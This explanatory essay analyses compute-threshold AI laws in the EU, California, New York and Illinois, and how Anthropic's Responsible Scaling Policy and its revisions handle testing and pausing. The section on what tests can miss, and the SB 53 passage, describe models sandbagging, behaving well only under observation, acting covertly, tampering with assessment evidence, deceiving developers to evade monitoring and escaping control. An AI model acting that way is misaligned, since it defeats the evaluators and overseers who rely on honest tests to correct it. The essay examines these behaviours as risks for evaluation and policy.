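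The EU's AI Act has a threshold ten times lower, at 10^25 FLOP. Under Article 51(2), the European Commission presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more compute than this poses "systemic risk", which roughly means a risk of large-scale harm across the EU. Unless the developer successfully rebuts this presumption, it has to evaluate the model, assess and reduce the systemic risks, keep the model secure and report serious incidents.

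The example run uses 20 times the threshold compute, and the Act has no revenue condition either. The lab must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that it will cross 10^25 FLOP, in practice around when it commits to the run. It must also assess the risks from developing the model, as well as from selling and using it.

These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. As adopted, the Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A new lab with no turnover would therefore face a fine of at most €15 million, a small fraction of what the training run costs. The Commission can also order a developer to withdraw a model from the EU market, which is probably the stronger threat. The Act doesn't apply to a lab that trains its model outside the EU and never offers it there.

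California's SB 1047 would have done the most to regulate training itself, but it never became law. The legislature passed it in August 2024. It covered models that took more than 10^26 FLOP and cost over $100 million to train. Before starting such a run, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol, protect the model against theft and make sure it could shut the model down completely. These requirements would have applied to the example lab's $280 million run.

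Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also feared it would give the public a false sense of security.

### California's $500 million condition

Exactly a year later, Newsom signed another bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) again uses a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, but it mostly requires developers to publish and report information. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025).

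SB 53 defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, also had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Nearly all the heavier duties fall on large frontier developers.

A large developer must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must cover how the company tests for dangerous abilities, what safeguards it applies, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it manages the risks of using a model internally. Every three months or so, the company must also send the state a summary of any assessments of those internal risks. "Catastrophic risk" here means a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or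 more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping human control.

The example lab doesn't have to do any of this. Before the run it has no duties under SB 53, because it becomes a frontier developer only when it starts training. From then on, it must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or retaliate against safety staff who report a serious danger. It must also report any "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk.

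The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. If someone steals the model's parameters, the lab has to report it only if the theft leads to death or injury. A model deceiving the lab to get around its monitoring counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. If a model broke into another company's systems during training, causing no injuries and modest damage, that would probably not count unless the model had also deceived its developer.

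When the lab releases the model, it has to publish a transparency report. The report must include the lab's website, a way to contact the lab, the release date, the languages and output types the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on them. Only large developers must add the findings of their catastrophic risk assessments.

If the lab doesn't release the model, it doesn't have to publish even the short report, so SB 53 leaves internal deployment by a lab of this kind almost unregulated.

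Investment doesn't count as revenue. Inflection had raised about $1.5 billion by the summer of 2023, but with a single chatbot as its product it almost certainly earned far less than $500 million. Its investors' revenues would have counted only if they had controlled the company. A new lab that belongs to a large corporation is therefore a large developer from the start, and the same is probably true if its founder controls one. Otherwise, a lab's status depends on the previous year's revenue, so one that earns its first billion dollars in 2027 becomes a large developer in January 2028.

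The California Legislature said in the bill that it wanted to avoid burdening "smaller companies behind the frontier". It conceded that these companies' models might pose catastrophic risks in future, and that more legislation might then be needed. But the example lab isn't behind the frontier, at least in compute. Revenue is a fair sign of whether a company can afford a compliance department, but a regulator can learn very little from it about what the company is training.

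### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act would have suited the example better as first enacted. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million worth of compute to train, according to A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. A "large developer" was one that had trained such a model and had spent over $100 million on compute in total. The lab's $280 million would have been enough, but it would have become a large developer only after finishing its first frontier model, so the law would not have covered that first run.

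The legislature then amended the act, replacing the spending condition with California's revenue condition and cutting the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*). The amendment became law on 27 March 2026 (PolicyRisk, *New York S 8828*, 2026). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

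Most of the amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, follows SB 53 closely. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, instead of the 15 days SB 53 allows. The act also bars a large developer from developing a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a current disclosure statement. This requirement is weaker than a licence to train, because the statement contains only the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, and the company doesn't have to describe the training run. A lab without revenue doesn't have to file.

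Illinois followed with SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026 and which also takes effect at the start of 2027, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. It sets the same two conditions, 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue. Unlike the other two states, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

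The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars the auditor from having a financial interest in the developer and gives the auditor access to the unredacted documents. The developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. Audits like these would catch a company that ignores its own framework, but a company that complies with a weak framework would pass because the auditor only checks compliance.

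The example lab is again in the lower tier. In both New York and Illinois, it must report incidents within 72 hours and publish the short transparency report when it releases a model. Illinois also protects the lab's safety staff from retaliation, while New York's law has no whistleblower provisions, as Davis Wright Tremaine points out. The states' penalties of $1 million and $3 million apply only to large developers, so the lab risks little if it neglects its few duties.

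The table shows what each rule requires, or would have required, of the lab.

| Rule | Threshold | Before training | During training | After training | Does lack of revenue spare the lab the heavier duties? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | 10^26 | Report the plan and the security measures | Keep the reports up to date | Report red-teaming results | No |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Notify the Commission | Assess and reduce risks, secure the model | Evaluate the model, report serious incidents | No |
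| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | 10^26 and $100 million | Safety protocol, shutdown ability, security | Follow the protocol | Assess the model before using or releasing it | No |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Nothing | Report critical incidents in 15 days | Short transparency report on release | Yes |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Nothing | Report critical incidents in 72 hours | Short transparency report on release | Yes |
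| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | Nothing | Report critical incidents in 72 hours | Short transparency report on release | Yes |

Of the rules now in force or about to be, only the EU's requires the lab to do anything before it starts training.

### Why lawmakers count operations

The best argument for a compute threshold is that a lab can apply it before the model exists, when no one can yet test the model's abilities. If the example lab plans a model with 1 trillion active parameters and 34 trillion training tokens, it can use the formula C ≈ 6ND to estimate that training will take about 2 × 10^26 FLOP.

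Heim and Koessler list several other advantages. Compute is easy to calculate. It tracks a model's average error, which tracks its abilities, which have some relation to the harm it could do. Outsiders can check it without learning anything about the model's design, because a company that rents out chips knows how many a customer used and for how long. A developer also can't easily cheat, because using less compute generally makes the model less capable.

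A high compute threshold also spares small companies, because training cost rises with compute. At the prices in the example, 10^26 FLOP costs about $140 million. The states' revenue condition therefore looks odd, since any developer that crosses the threshold has already spent more than $100 million on a single run and can surely afford to write down how it will test the model. The condition will matter more as computing gets cheaper. Epoch AI projects that chips will deliver about 1.3 times as many operations per dollar each year, which would bring the cost of 10^26 FLOP down to around $50 million in four years.

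Heim and Koessler recommend compute as a first filter for deciding whose models regulators should examine more closely, not as a measure of danger. They say tests of what a model can do should then determine which safeguards it needs. The EU's rules more or less follow this plan. The three states follow it only for companies with enough revenue. Their laws use compute to identify the example lab but then require almost no further scrutiny of it.

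### Where compute misleads

Sara Hooker, then head of research at the AI company Cohere, argued in 2024 that compute is a poor proxy for risk and that thresholds may quickly become obsolete. Heim and Koessler reply that she overlooks the purpose of the thresholds, which is to filter models for a proper examination. They say such a filter doesn't have to be accurate, and that other laws can deal with some small but dangerous models. Biden's order, for example, had a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA.

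This reply works better for harmless models above the threshold than for dangerous ones below it. Testing a harmless model wastes some of the lab's time, but a dangerous model below the threshold never triggers the tests. Newsom's objection to SB 1047 was about such models, and it applies equally to SB 53, which he signed.

The number of such models is likely to grow as algorithms improve. Epoch AI cites estimates that developers need between 1.8 and 5.3 times less compute each year to reach a given level of ability. If so, a model that took 10^26 FLOP to train when Biden signed his order would have taken between 7 × 10^23 and 1.7 × 10^25 three years later. The higher figure is just above the EU's threshold, and the lower one is far below every compute threshold in the table. Google's small Gemma model already scores higher than GPT-4 and almost certainly took less compute, and the Chinese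 lab DeepSeek has also matched GPT-4 with less compute.

Heim and Koessler accept that algorithms weaken the link between compute and risk, but they expect this to happen gradually, which would give regulators time to adjust. The EU can raise or lower its threshold. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year and may recommend changes, according to the National Law Review, but legislators have to make them. New York's officials must recommend any updates in annual reports that start in 2028, when the original 10^26 threshold will be more than four years old.

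Avoiding these laws may also be easier than Heim and Koessler suggest. The example lab could halve its run to just under 10^26 FLOP and escape all three state laws. Under the scaling law that Hoffmann's team fitted, halving the compute raises the part of a model's error that more compute can remove by only a little over a tenth. If Epoch AI's range is right, better algorithms would make up for the lost compute within roughly 5 to 14 months. The lab would avoid so few duties that it probably wouldn't bother, though a large developer would have more reason to.

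A developer can also get round a threshold by distillation, which means training a smaller model on the output of a larger one. The smaller model's training may take very little compute, even though its abilities come from a run far above the threshold. New York's original act covered distilled models that cost over $5 million to train, but the amended version doesn't mention them. A lab that distils somebody else's model may not count as a frontier developer, though one that trained the larger model itself still does.

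### Whether to count reinforcement learning

Developers and lawmakers also have to agree on which operations to count. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training. They argued that scaling laws describe pre-training, and that later training usually adds about 1% to the compute, or at most about 14% in nearly all the cases they knew. Counting later training would also mean recalculating the total repeatedly, because many companies keep adjusting the same model.

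The legislators in all three states instead defined training compute to include the original training run and any later fine-tuning or RL. The EU's recitals, which explain how to read the Act, also include the compute a developer uses to generate artificial training data.

The legislators were probably right to count compute used after pre-training. Heim and Koessler themselves cite research that found improvements after pre-training could help as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in compute. They were also writing when most developers still used little RL. If the lab uses 8 × 10^25 FLOP for pre-training and another 4 × 10^25 for RL that teaches the model to write code and use a browser, the total is 1.2 × 10^26, which is over the 10^26 threshold. Counting only pre-training would put the lab under it, although RL is where the model gets the tools and habits that could make it dangerous during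 the run.

No threshold in the table counts the compute that a finished model uses to answer questions. A reasoning model can do better on a hard problem if it works for longer, so its owner can get better results after training without getting closer to a threshold. But if a lab stops training below the threshold, releases the model and resumes RL a few months later, the new operations count towards the total. If the total then passes the threshold, the lab becomes a frontier developer because of a model that is already in use.

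### How many models will cross the thresholds

A compute threshold is useful only if regulators can handle the models it covers. Two groups published forecasts in the spring of 2025, before most of these laws existed.

Epoch AI first estimated the size of the largest training run by projecting how much developers would spend on hardware, how many operations each dollar would buy and how long the run would last. It then assumed that the compute used for other models would follow the same pattern relative to the largest run as it has since 2010, with an adjustment for how many models cluster near the top. It drew models at random from that distribution to estimate how many would exceed each threshold.

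Their middle scenario has about 80 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by 2028 and 235 by 2030. The 2030 count drops to 61 if investment levels off and the largest cluster that year costs $30 billion, and rises to 528 if investment booms and the cluster costs $1 trillion. The researchers first assumed even more spending, but lowered it when they worked out how much electricity the runs would need.

Kumar and Manning instead started from the total compute used for AI. They expected it to grow about 4.1-fold a year, an average of two estimates, 3.4 and 6.3, with three times as much weight on the lower one. They assumed that 40% of it would go into training models for release in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They then divided this training compute among models of different sizes in the same way as it was divided from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, for instance, about 90% of training compute went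 into models within a factor of ten of the largest.

| Threshold | Models by the end of 2028, middle estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP (EU) | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| 10^26 FLOP (US states) | 81 | 45 to 148 |

Kumar and Manning's number for 10^26 is about the same as Epoch AI's, but a year later. This rough agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the forecasts were independent, because both groups used Epoch AI's database of notable models. The database leaves out any model that a developer trained and never announced, so both forecasts have that gap.

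Some models above a compute threshold aren't covered by the law. For example, the EU's rules don't apply to a model that is available only in China, and it was unclear in 2025 whether an image or video generator counts as general-purpose. But a company that modifies someone else's model may take on duties of its own, which would increase the number covered.

According to Kumar and Manning, 2 publicly available models were above 10^26 FLOP in April 2025, and about 30 were above 10^25. It is hard to count them reliably for late 2026 because leading developers now publish fewer details of their training. Epoch AI projected about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, but that figure could be far off and no one outside the labs would be able to tell. SB 53 doesn't require developers to include a model's training compute in their transparency reports.

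The frameworks and audits in the state laws apply to companies, and each company needs only one framework for all its models. A hundred models made by ten companies would therefore need only ten frameworks. The EU requires evaluations of individual models and has the lowest threshold, so growth in the number of models will probably add the most work there.

### Other places to draw the line

A law could keep the number of covered models manageable by tying its threshold to the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning expect a threshold set at a tenth of the largest run to cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year, with a 90% range of 6 to 35. The example run would be covered today, since the largest known run, Grok 4's, is 2.5 times as large. It would no longer be covered once somebody trained a model with more than 2 × 10^27 FLOP.

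A compute threshold that rises as labs train larger models would suit a regulator with a small staff, but a lab's model doesn't become safer when a rival trains a larger one. A moving threshold makes sense if the main worry is new abilities that nobody has studied, but less sense if the worry is that a model can help someone build a biological weapon, because that ability stays dangerous when it is no longer new.

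Lawmakers could instead count effective compute, which accounts for better algorithms. Heim and Koessler agree that it is a better guide to risk, but it is much harder to measure. Using Epoch AI's range for algorithmic progress, the lab's 2 × 10^26 FLOP in late 2026 would equal between about 1.2 × 10^27 and 3 × 10^28 FLOP in 2023 terms. A company and its regulator could spend years disputing where in that 25-fold range the correct figure lies.

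A threshold based on the developer avoids some of these problems. A lab with a careless security team or a habit of using untested models internally is a risk regardless of which of its models exceed the compute threshold. The three states already combine a compute threshold with one based on the developer's revenue, but revenue is the wrong measure for a new lab, which spends a great deal before it earns anything. New York's original measure, total spending on compute, was better. If it had included planned spending, it would have covered the example lab before the training run. Such a measure would need careful accounting rules, since a lab may get chips from an investor in return for shares, but tax authorities already handle harder cases.

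Thresholds based on capability or risk would be closest to what people fear. Heim and Koessler rule them out as a first filter because they come too late, and suggest combining compute either with them or with a model's number of users. In the EU, the Commission can similarly decide that a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk because of its abilities or reach.

SB 53 already requires large developers to set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger safeguards. Each company, not the state, chooses its own levels and tests, and must then follow what it has published. An established lab can base these choices on some evidence by testing its last model before it trains a larger one. The example lab has no earlier model, so for evidence it would have to test its first large model during training or rely on what other labs had found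 at a similar scale, and no US law requires it to do either.

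## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and testing before a larger model is trained

A developer cannot test a model that doesn't exist yet, so it has to use a substitute to judge a larger run in advance. It can train small models and extrapolate from their results, test the large model at set points during training, or test its previous model and argue that the next one won't be different enough to be dangerous. Anthropic has tried all three since September 2023, when it published its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic says it was the first major AI company to publish such a policy.

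The tests are capability evaluations, which check whether a model can do something dangerous, such as help make a weapon or attack a network. In some other industries, regulators limit the risk itself. US aviation rules, for example, allow a failure that prevents safe flight at most once in a billion flight hours. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, would like AI companies to work towards such limits, but they consider current estimates of AI risk too unreliable to base decisions on. For now, they recommend that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds and use judgments about acceptable risk to set them.

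### Forecasting from smaller models

The best-known forecast is in OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4. Shortly after the run started, OpenAI's researchers fitted a curve to models that they had trained in the same way with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute:

L(C) = aC^b + c

L is again the average error, measured on some of the company's own code that was not in the training data, and C is the training compute. The constants a, b and c come from the small models. GPT-4's final error was very close to the curve.

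They also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve exercises from HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, this time using models with at most a thousandth of the compute. The prediction was again accurate for a group of 23 problems. The method averages the logarithm of the success rate, and the logarithm of zero is undefined, so the researchers used only problems that every small model could solve at least once in a very large number of attempts. They could predict how a rare ability would become common, but they could not predict the appearance of abilities that the small models lacked altogether, which are the ones a safety team worries about most.

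In a task called Hindsight Neglect, a model has to say whether somebody was right to take a bet, given the odds and how the bet turned out. OpenAI also reported that its earlier models had got worse at this task as they got larger, because they increasingly judged the bet by its outcome. GPT-4 got almost every case right, although anyone extrapolating from the earlier models would have expected it to do even worse than they did.

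Later research suggests that such surprises are common. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho reexamined published data on how test scores change with scale and found a predictable trend in only 39% of cases. Apparently harmless changes to an experiment could make a trend disappear.

Anthropic (2023) promised in the first version of its policy to make internal forecasts before every training run, including the chance that the model would reach the next level of danger. It described these forecasts as information for executives and the board, not as hard commitments. Not making them binding was probably right, because such forecasts have limited accuracy, but it also meant that a worrying forecast alone would not have stopped a run.

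### The 2023 policy: a test at every fourfold increase

The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which Anthropic loosely based on the US government's biosafety levels for dangerous germs. Anthropic put Claude 2, its best model at the time, at ASL-2, the level for models that show some early signs of dangerous abilities but are too unreliable for them to matter much. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it passed half of a set of tests for early signs of replicating on its own. Anthropic used "catastrophe" to mean something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

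Anthropic measured the added risk against search engines and textbooks. It deliberately left out other companies' models, writing that if another company's model posed a catastrophic risk, that would not make it acceptable for Anthropic's to do so. This closes the main loophole in judging models by added risk, which is that a company could excuse a dangerous model by pointing to another company's equally dangerous one.

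Each level required two sets of safeguards. Anthropic had to have one set in place before anyone used the model, inside or outside the company. It needed the other set before training the model. This second set was mostly security, because a thief could misuse a model that Anthropic never released. For ASL-3, security had to be strong enough that criminals and terrorist groups were unlikely to succeed in stealing the model's parameters, and that stealing them would be expensive even for a state.

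Anthropic promised to test its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including in the middle of a training run, to find out when a model was approaching the next level. It would also test every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and new tools. It designed the tests to give warning before a model reached that level, with a sixfold safety margin in effective compute.

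The sixfold safety buffer follows from testing at every fourfold increase in effective compute. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at 60 units, so the tests should give a warning at 10. In the worst case, the lab tests at 9.9 units and gets no warning. The next test is due at 39.6 units, which is still below 60. The lab can keep training while it waits for those results, until it reaches 60 units, about 1.5 times the compute used at the time of that test.

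Suppose a training run uses 100 times the compute of the last model the lab tested and lasts 100 days. Tests fall due at 4, 16 and 64 times the old model's compute, and again when the run ends. If compute is measured by counting operations, the first three tests fall on days 4, 16 and 64. But Anthropic defined effective compute by results, such as the model's average error, and a very large model does badly at first because it has seen so little text. If the new model has ten times the parameters and will train on ten times the data, then by the formula from Hoffmann's team its error on day 4 would be about 1.94, the same as the finished old model's. It would not match a finished model with four times the compute, and so reach the first test, until about day 10.

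| Test due at | Day, counting operations | Day, going by average error | Days left to finish testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 4 | 10 | 3 |
| 16 times | 16 | 26 | 9 |
| 64 times | 64 | 71 | 26 |
| 100 times (end of run) | 100 | 100 | Training is over |

The last column gives the worst case, in which the previous test result fell just short of triggering the alarm and training continues during the tests. Three days is very little time for serious tests, which Anthropic itself warned might take a long time because they probably require fine-tuning the half-trained model. A lab would have to interrupt the run for the early tests or do them hastily. The exact number of days depends on the formula's disputed constants. The figures also don't account for the drop in error that usually occurs late in a run, when developers make smaller adjustments to the parameters.

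The schedule also assumes that a lab has an earlier model to measure from, so a lab that has never trained one has no baseline for the fourfold increases. Inflection did have a baseline, Inflection-1, which was much smaller than GPT-4. A model 100 times the size of GPT-4 would have been 2,500 times the size of Inflection-1, with five tests along the way.

If a test triggered a warning and the safeguards for the next level were ready, Anthropic could apply them and continue training. Otherwise, it had to pause training and find out how dangerous the model was. If the test had been too sensitive, the company could write a better one, but it had to update the published policy before training resumed. If the model was close to the next level, training had to wait for the safeguards. If the model had already passed that level, Anthropic would lock down the parameters immediately, and senior managers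 would consider deleting them.

Anthropic also promised to run its finances so that it could afford a pause. It allowed one big exception, for an emergency in which an actor such as a rogue state was scaling AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent.

Nobody outside Anthropic could enforce the policy. The company wrote and ran the tests and interpreted the results, and its board could change the rules after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to keep the company to its mission. Still, Anthropic had named results that would stop a training run, unlike Inflection in its policy the following month.

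### Arguing from the previous model

After a year, Anthropic reviewed how well it had kept to the policy, and the results are still on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026). The company had finished one round of tests three days late. It had run some tests without basic techniques for getting the best out of a model, such as letting it reason step by step or picking the best of several answers. In one domain, it had not explicitly designed the tests to establish the sixfold margin.

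The three days hardly matter, but the missing margin is more serious because without it, a test at every fourfold increase can come too late. Anthropic considered the risk minimal because abilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale at the time, but it acknowledged that it might need quantitative predictions later.

In version 2.0, from October 2024, Anthropic dropped the fixed margin without setting a new one, explaining that the science of evaluations was not mature enough to say how large a margin should be. It kept the test at every fourfold increase but lengthened the three-month interval to six, because the frequent deadlines had left its teams too little time to improve their methods. Instead of relying on a fixed list of tests, staff now had to make a positive case that a model was far enough from each capability threshold, with informal estimates of how further scaling would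 change the results.

This is the third substitute, and it works best when the old model fails badly and the new run is a small step up. If a model can't complete any part of a cyberattack, its developer can say with some confidence that a model trained with twice the compute won't complete the whole attack. The argument is much weaker for a model trained with 100 times the compute. Engineers call a structured argument of this kind, backed by evidence, a safety case.

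The argument also gets weaker as models approach a threshold. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model needed them. In February 2026 it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for AI research, but said that it was getting harder to be confident of this and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like.

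Some thresholds also changed. Under the 2023 policy, passing the tests for autonomous replication would have triggered ASL-3. Under version 2.0, it only led to more testing and faster preparation, because Anthropic now believed that such abilities did not require ASL-3 at the levels it had first considered. Anthropic may well be right, since the original threshold was partly a placeholder, and a company should be able to fix a bad one. But outsiders can't easily tell a correction from a convenient change of mind, especially when a model is about to reach the threshold.

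In May 2025, after these revisions, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still opened with its central promise, a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

### Why Anthropic dropped the pledge

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) instead separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Most of the stricter measures are in the second group, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them on its own.

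Two kinds of document replaced the fixed levels. In a Frontier Safety Roadmap, the company sets itself public goals and then reports whether it has met them. One goal from February was to get better at finding ways round its own safeguards than all the participants in its bug-bounty programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* record this as completed on 6 October 2026, nearly three months early. The company also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, which covers its public models and any internal ones that add significant risk. In it, Anthropic must explain why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks.

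Version 3.0 of the policy doesn't require a Risk Report before any particular training run. Anthropic could start a run 100 times larger than its last the day after publishing a report, and wouldn't have to stop and test at 4, 16 or 64 times the last run's size.

Anthropic's reason was a collective action problem. If one developer pauses and the others don't, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose the ability to do safety research on the best models. The company said this hadn't happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for. Suleyman had used a similar argument for taking part. Anthropic's version is more careful because it is about how a pause would affect overall risk, but any lab can make the same argument.

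Version 3.0 puts limits on the argument. Anthropic must admit when its models pose significant absolute risks, even if they add little to the risk rivals have already created. If a decision to go ahead depends heavily on marginal risk, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the Risk Report.

The company also still promises to delay in two situations. One is when it has or will soon have a model that could dramatically accelerate research, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It will then delay until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The other is when all competitors with such models have strong safety measures, which Anthropic will match before it continues. Neither promise applies to a close race in which even one of those competitors lacks such measures, and leads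 at the frontier have recently been short.

Anthropic clarified in April that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. It has since used that freedom. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur, November 2026) reported that the company had postponed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks.

The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had broken promises that many people relied on when making important decisions. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, listed the loss of any unilateral commitment to slow or stop among his complaints against the company. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, also by thezvi, reports that Dario Amodei responded by citing, among other things, Anthropic's support for SB 53, its strict filters on biology questions and its delay in releasing Mythos. Those choices involved some sacrifice, but they don't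 replace the lost commitment, because people can't tell from them what the company will do next time.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a stop or pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

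How much was lost when Anthropic dropped the pledge depends on how binding one thinks it was. Anthropic could always amend the policy, and it did so when the pledge looked likely to become expensive. But a promise to pause is most useful when pausing would hurt the company, and a promise that applies mainly to a company with a comfortable lead leaves out the situation people were worried about. This is a discouraging precedent for a new lab, because Anthropic had more money, more safety staff and a stronger reputation to protect than any newcomer, and it still decided that it could not keep such a promise by itself.

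In later revisions, Anthropic gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers, and rewrote the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. By July 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4.

### When other developers test

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared twelve companies' policies as of December 2025. Nine companies addressed when or how often they test, and eight had conditions for halting the development of a model. xAI's policy had neither. METR found that companies typically test during training and before and after deployment. A new model can't be tested before it is trained, and most of the rules apply only once a test has found something.

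| Company | During training | Before internal use | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Security controls at "High" ability, further safeguards at "Critical" | "Critical" safeguards apply even if no release is planned | No release at "High" until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk |
| Google DeepMind | Development halts if safeguards aren't ready | Review before large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research | Release halts if safeguards aren't ready |
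| Meta | Development stops if the risk is critical and Meta can't reduce it | Only a core research team has access if the risk is high | Release halts if safeguards aren't ready |

The safeguards OpenAI needs while developing a model depend on how it defines its two levels. It reserves "Critical" for abilities that create a kind of threat with no ready precedent, such as helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new biological threat. A model that helps a novice make a known biological threat is "High". For a "High" model, OpenAI must protect the parameters from theft during development, but the safeguards against misuse can wait until release.

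### What the tests can miss

A test is only useful if the model behaves in it as it would elsewhere. A model that recognises a test could do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, or behave well only while someone is watching. In 2023 Anthropic mentioned this as a possible difficulty with ASL-4 models, which then seemed far off. By August 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) listed among its limitations that models might recognise tests more often and be better at acting covertly than the company believed, and that relevant abilities or tendencies might change suddenly with scale. Any of these would make the previous model a weaker guide to a much larger one.

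Testers can fine-tune a model to do its best, watch how it behaves in ordinary use and examine its internal calculations for signs that it has noticed the test, but none of these methods gives certainty. Version 3.0 also raises the problem that AI systems may soon do much of the research behind a risk assessment. Readers of the assessment would then have to consider that a model might have tampered with the evidence.

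Another weakness is that testers may not bring out everything a model can do, and somebody else may get more out of it later. Anthropic tried to allow for this in 2023 by counting a model as ASL-3 if anyone could bring out the dangerous ability with extra work costing less than 1% of the original training, since that is enough to stop a model from refusing requests. For the example lab's $280 million run, 1% is $2.8 million. For a run 100 times the size of GPT-4's, it would be about $30 million, which a government could easily afford. But testers can only use the techniques that exist when they test. If someone later found a better one, Anthropic planned to stop offering the model to new customers and review how existing ones used it, which a developer can't do if it has published the model's parameters.

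It also matters who decides that a model has reached a threshold. The clearest recent example is Anthropic's threshold for AI research. One way to meet it is for AI to help double the pace of progress, so that abilities improve as much in one year as they otherwise would in two. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that the available signs pointed to an acceleration of less than a factor of 2. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) says that METR had access to the unredacted report and calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures.

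METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner notes that most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's broader study put the current pace at about twice the earlier one, with a range from 1.3 to 3. That range is too wide to establish whether the factor is above or below 2, so the question required a judgement, which Anthropic made.

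Outsiders could not check the judgement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this made METR's work harder to verify. He argues in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that publishing the details would have given other labs a roadmap for going faster. That is a reasonable worry, but it also means the public is least likely to see the best evidence about this danger.

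Other reviews give outsiders less evidence. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, say that they worked only from Anthropic's internal report and that Anthropic could have vetoed publication. The company removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

On 9 November, Anthropic published an assessment that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The next day, it told investors in a stock market filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress. Zinner points out that both can be true, because the assessment is about a single model and the filing is about where the research is heading.

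Forecasting thus became the basis of a formal safety decision, unlike in 2023. This has an advantage because test scores show an acceleration only after the research behind them is finished. Anthropic admitted in a filing that it had previously failed to notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. But it did not say which models it meant, how much faster it expected to go, or when.

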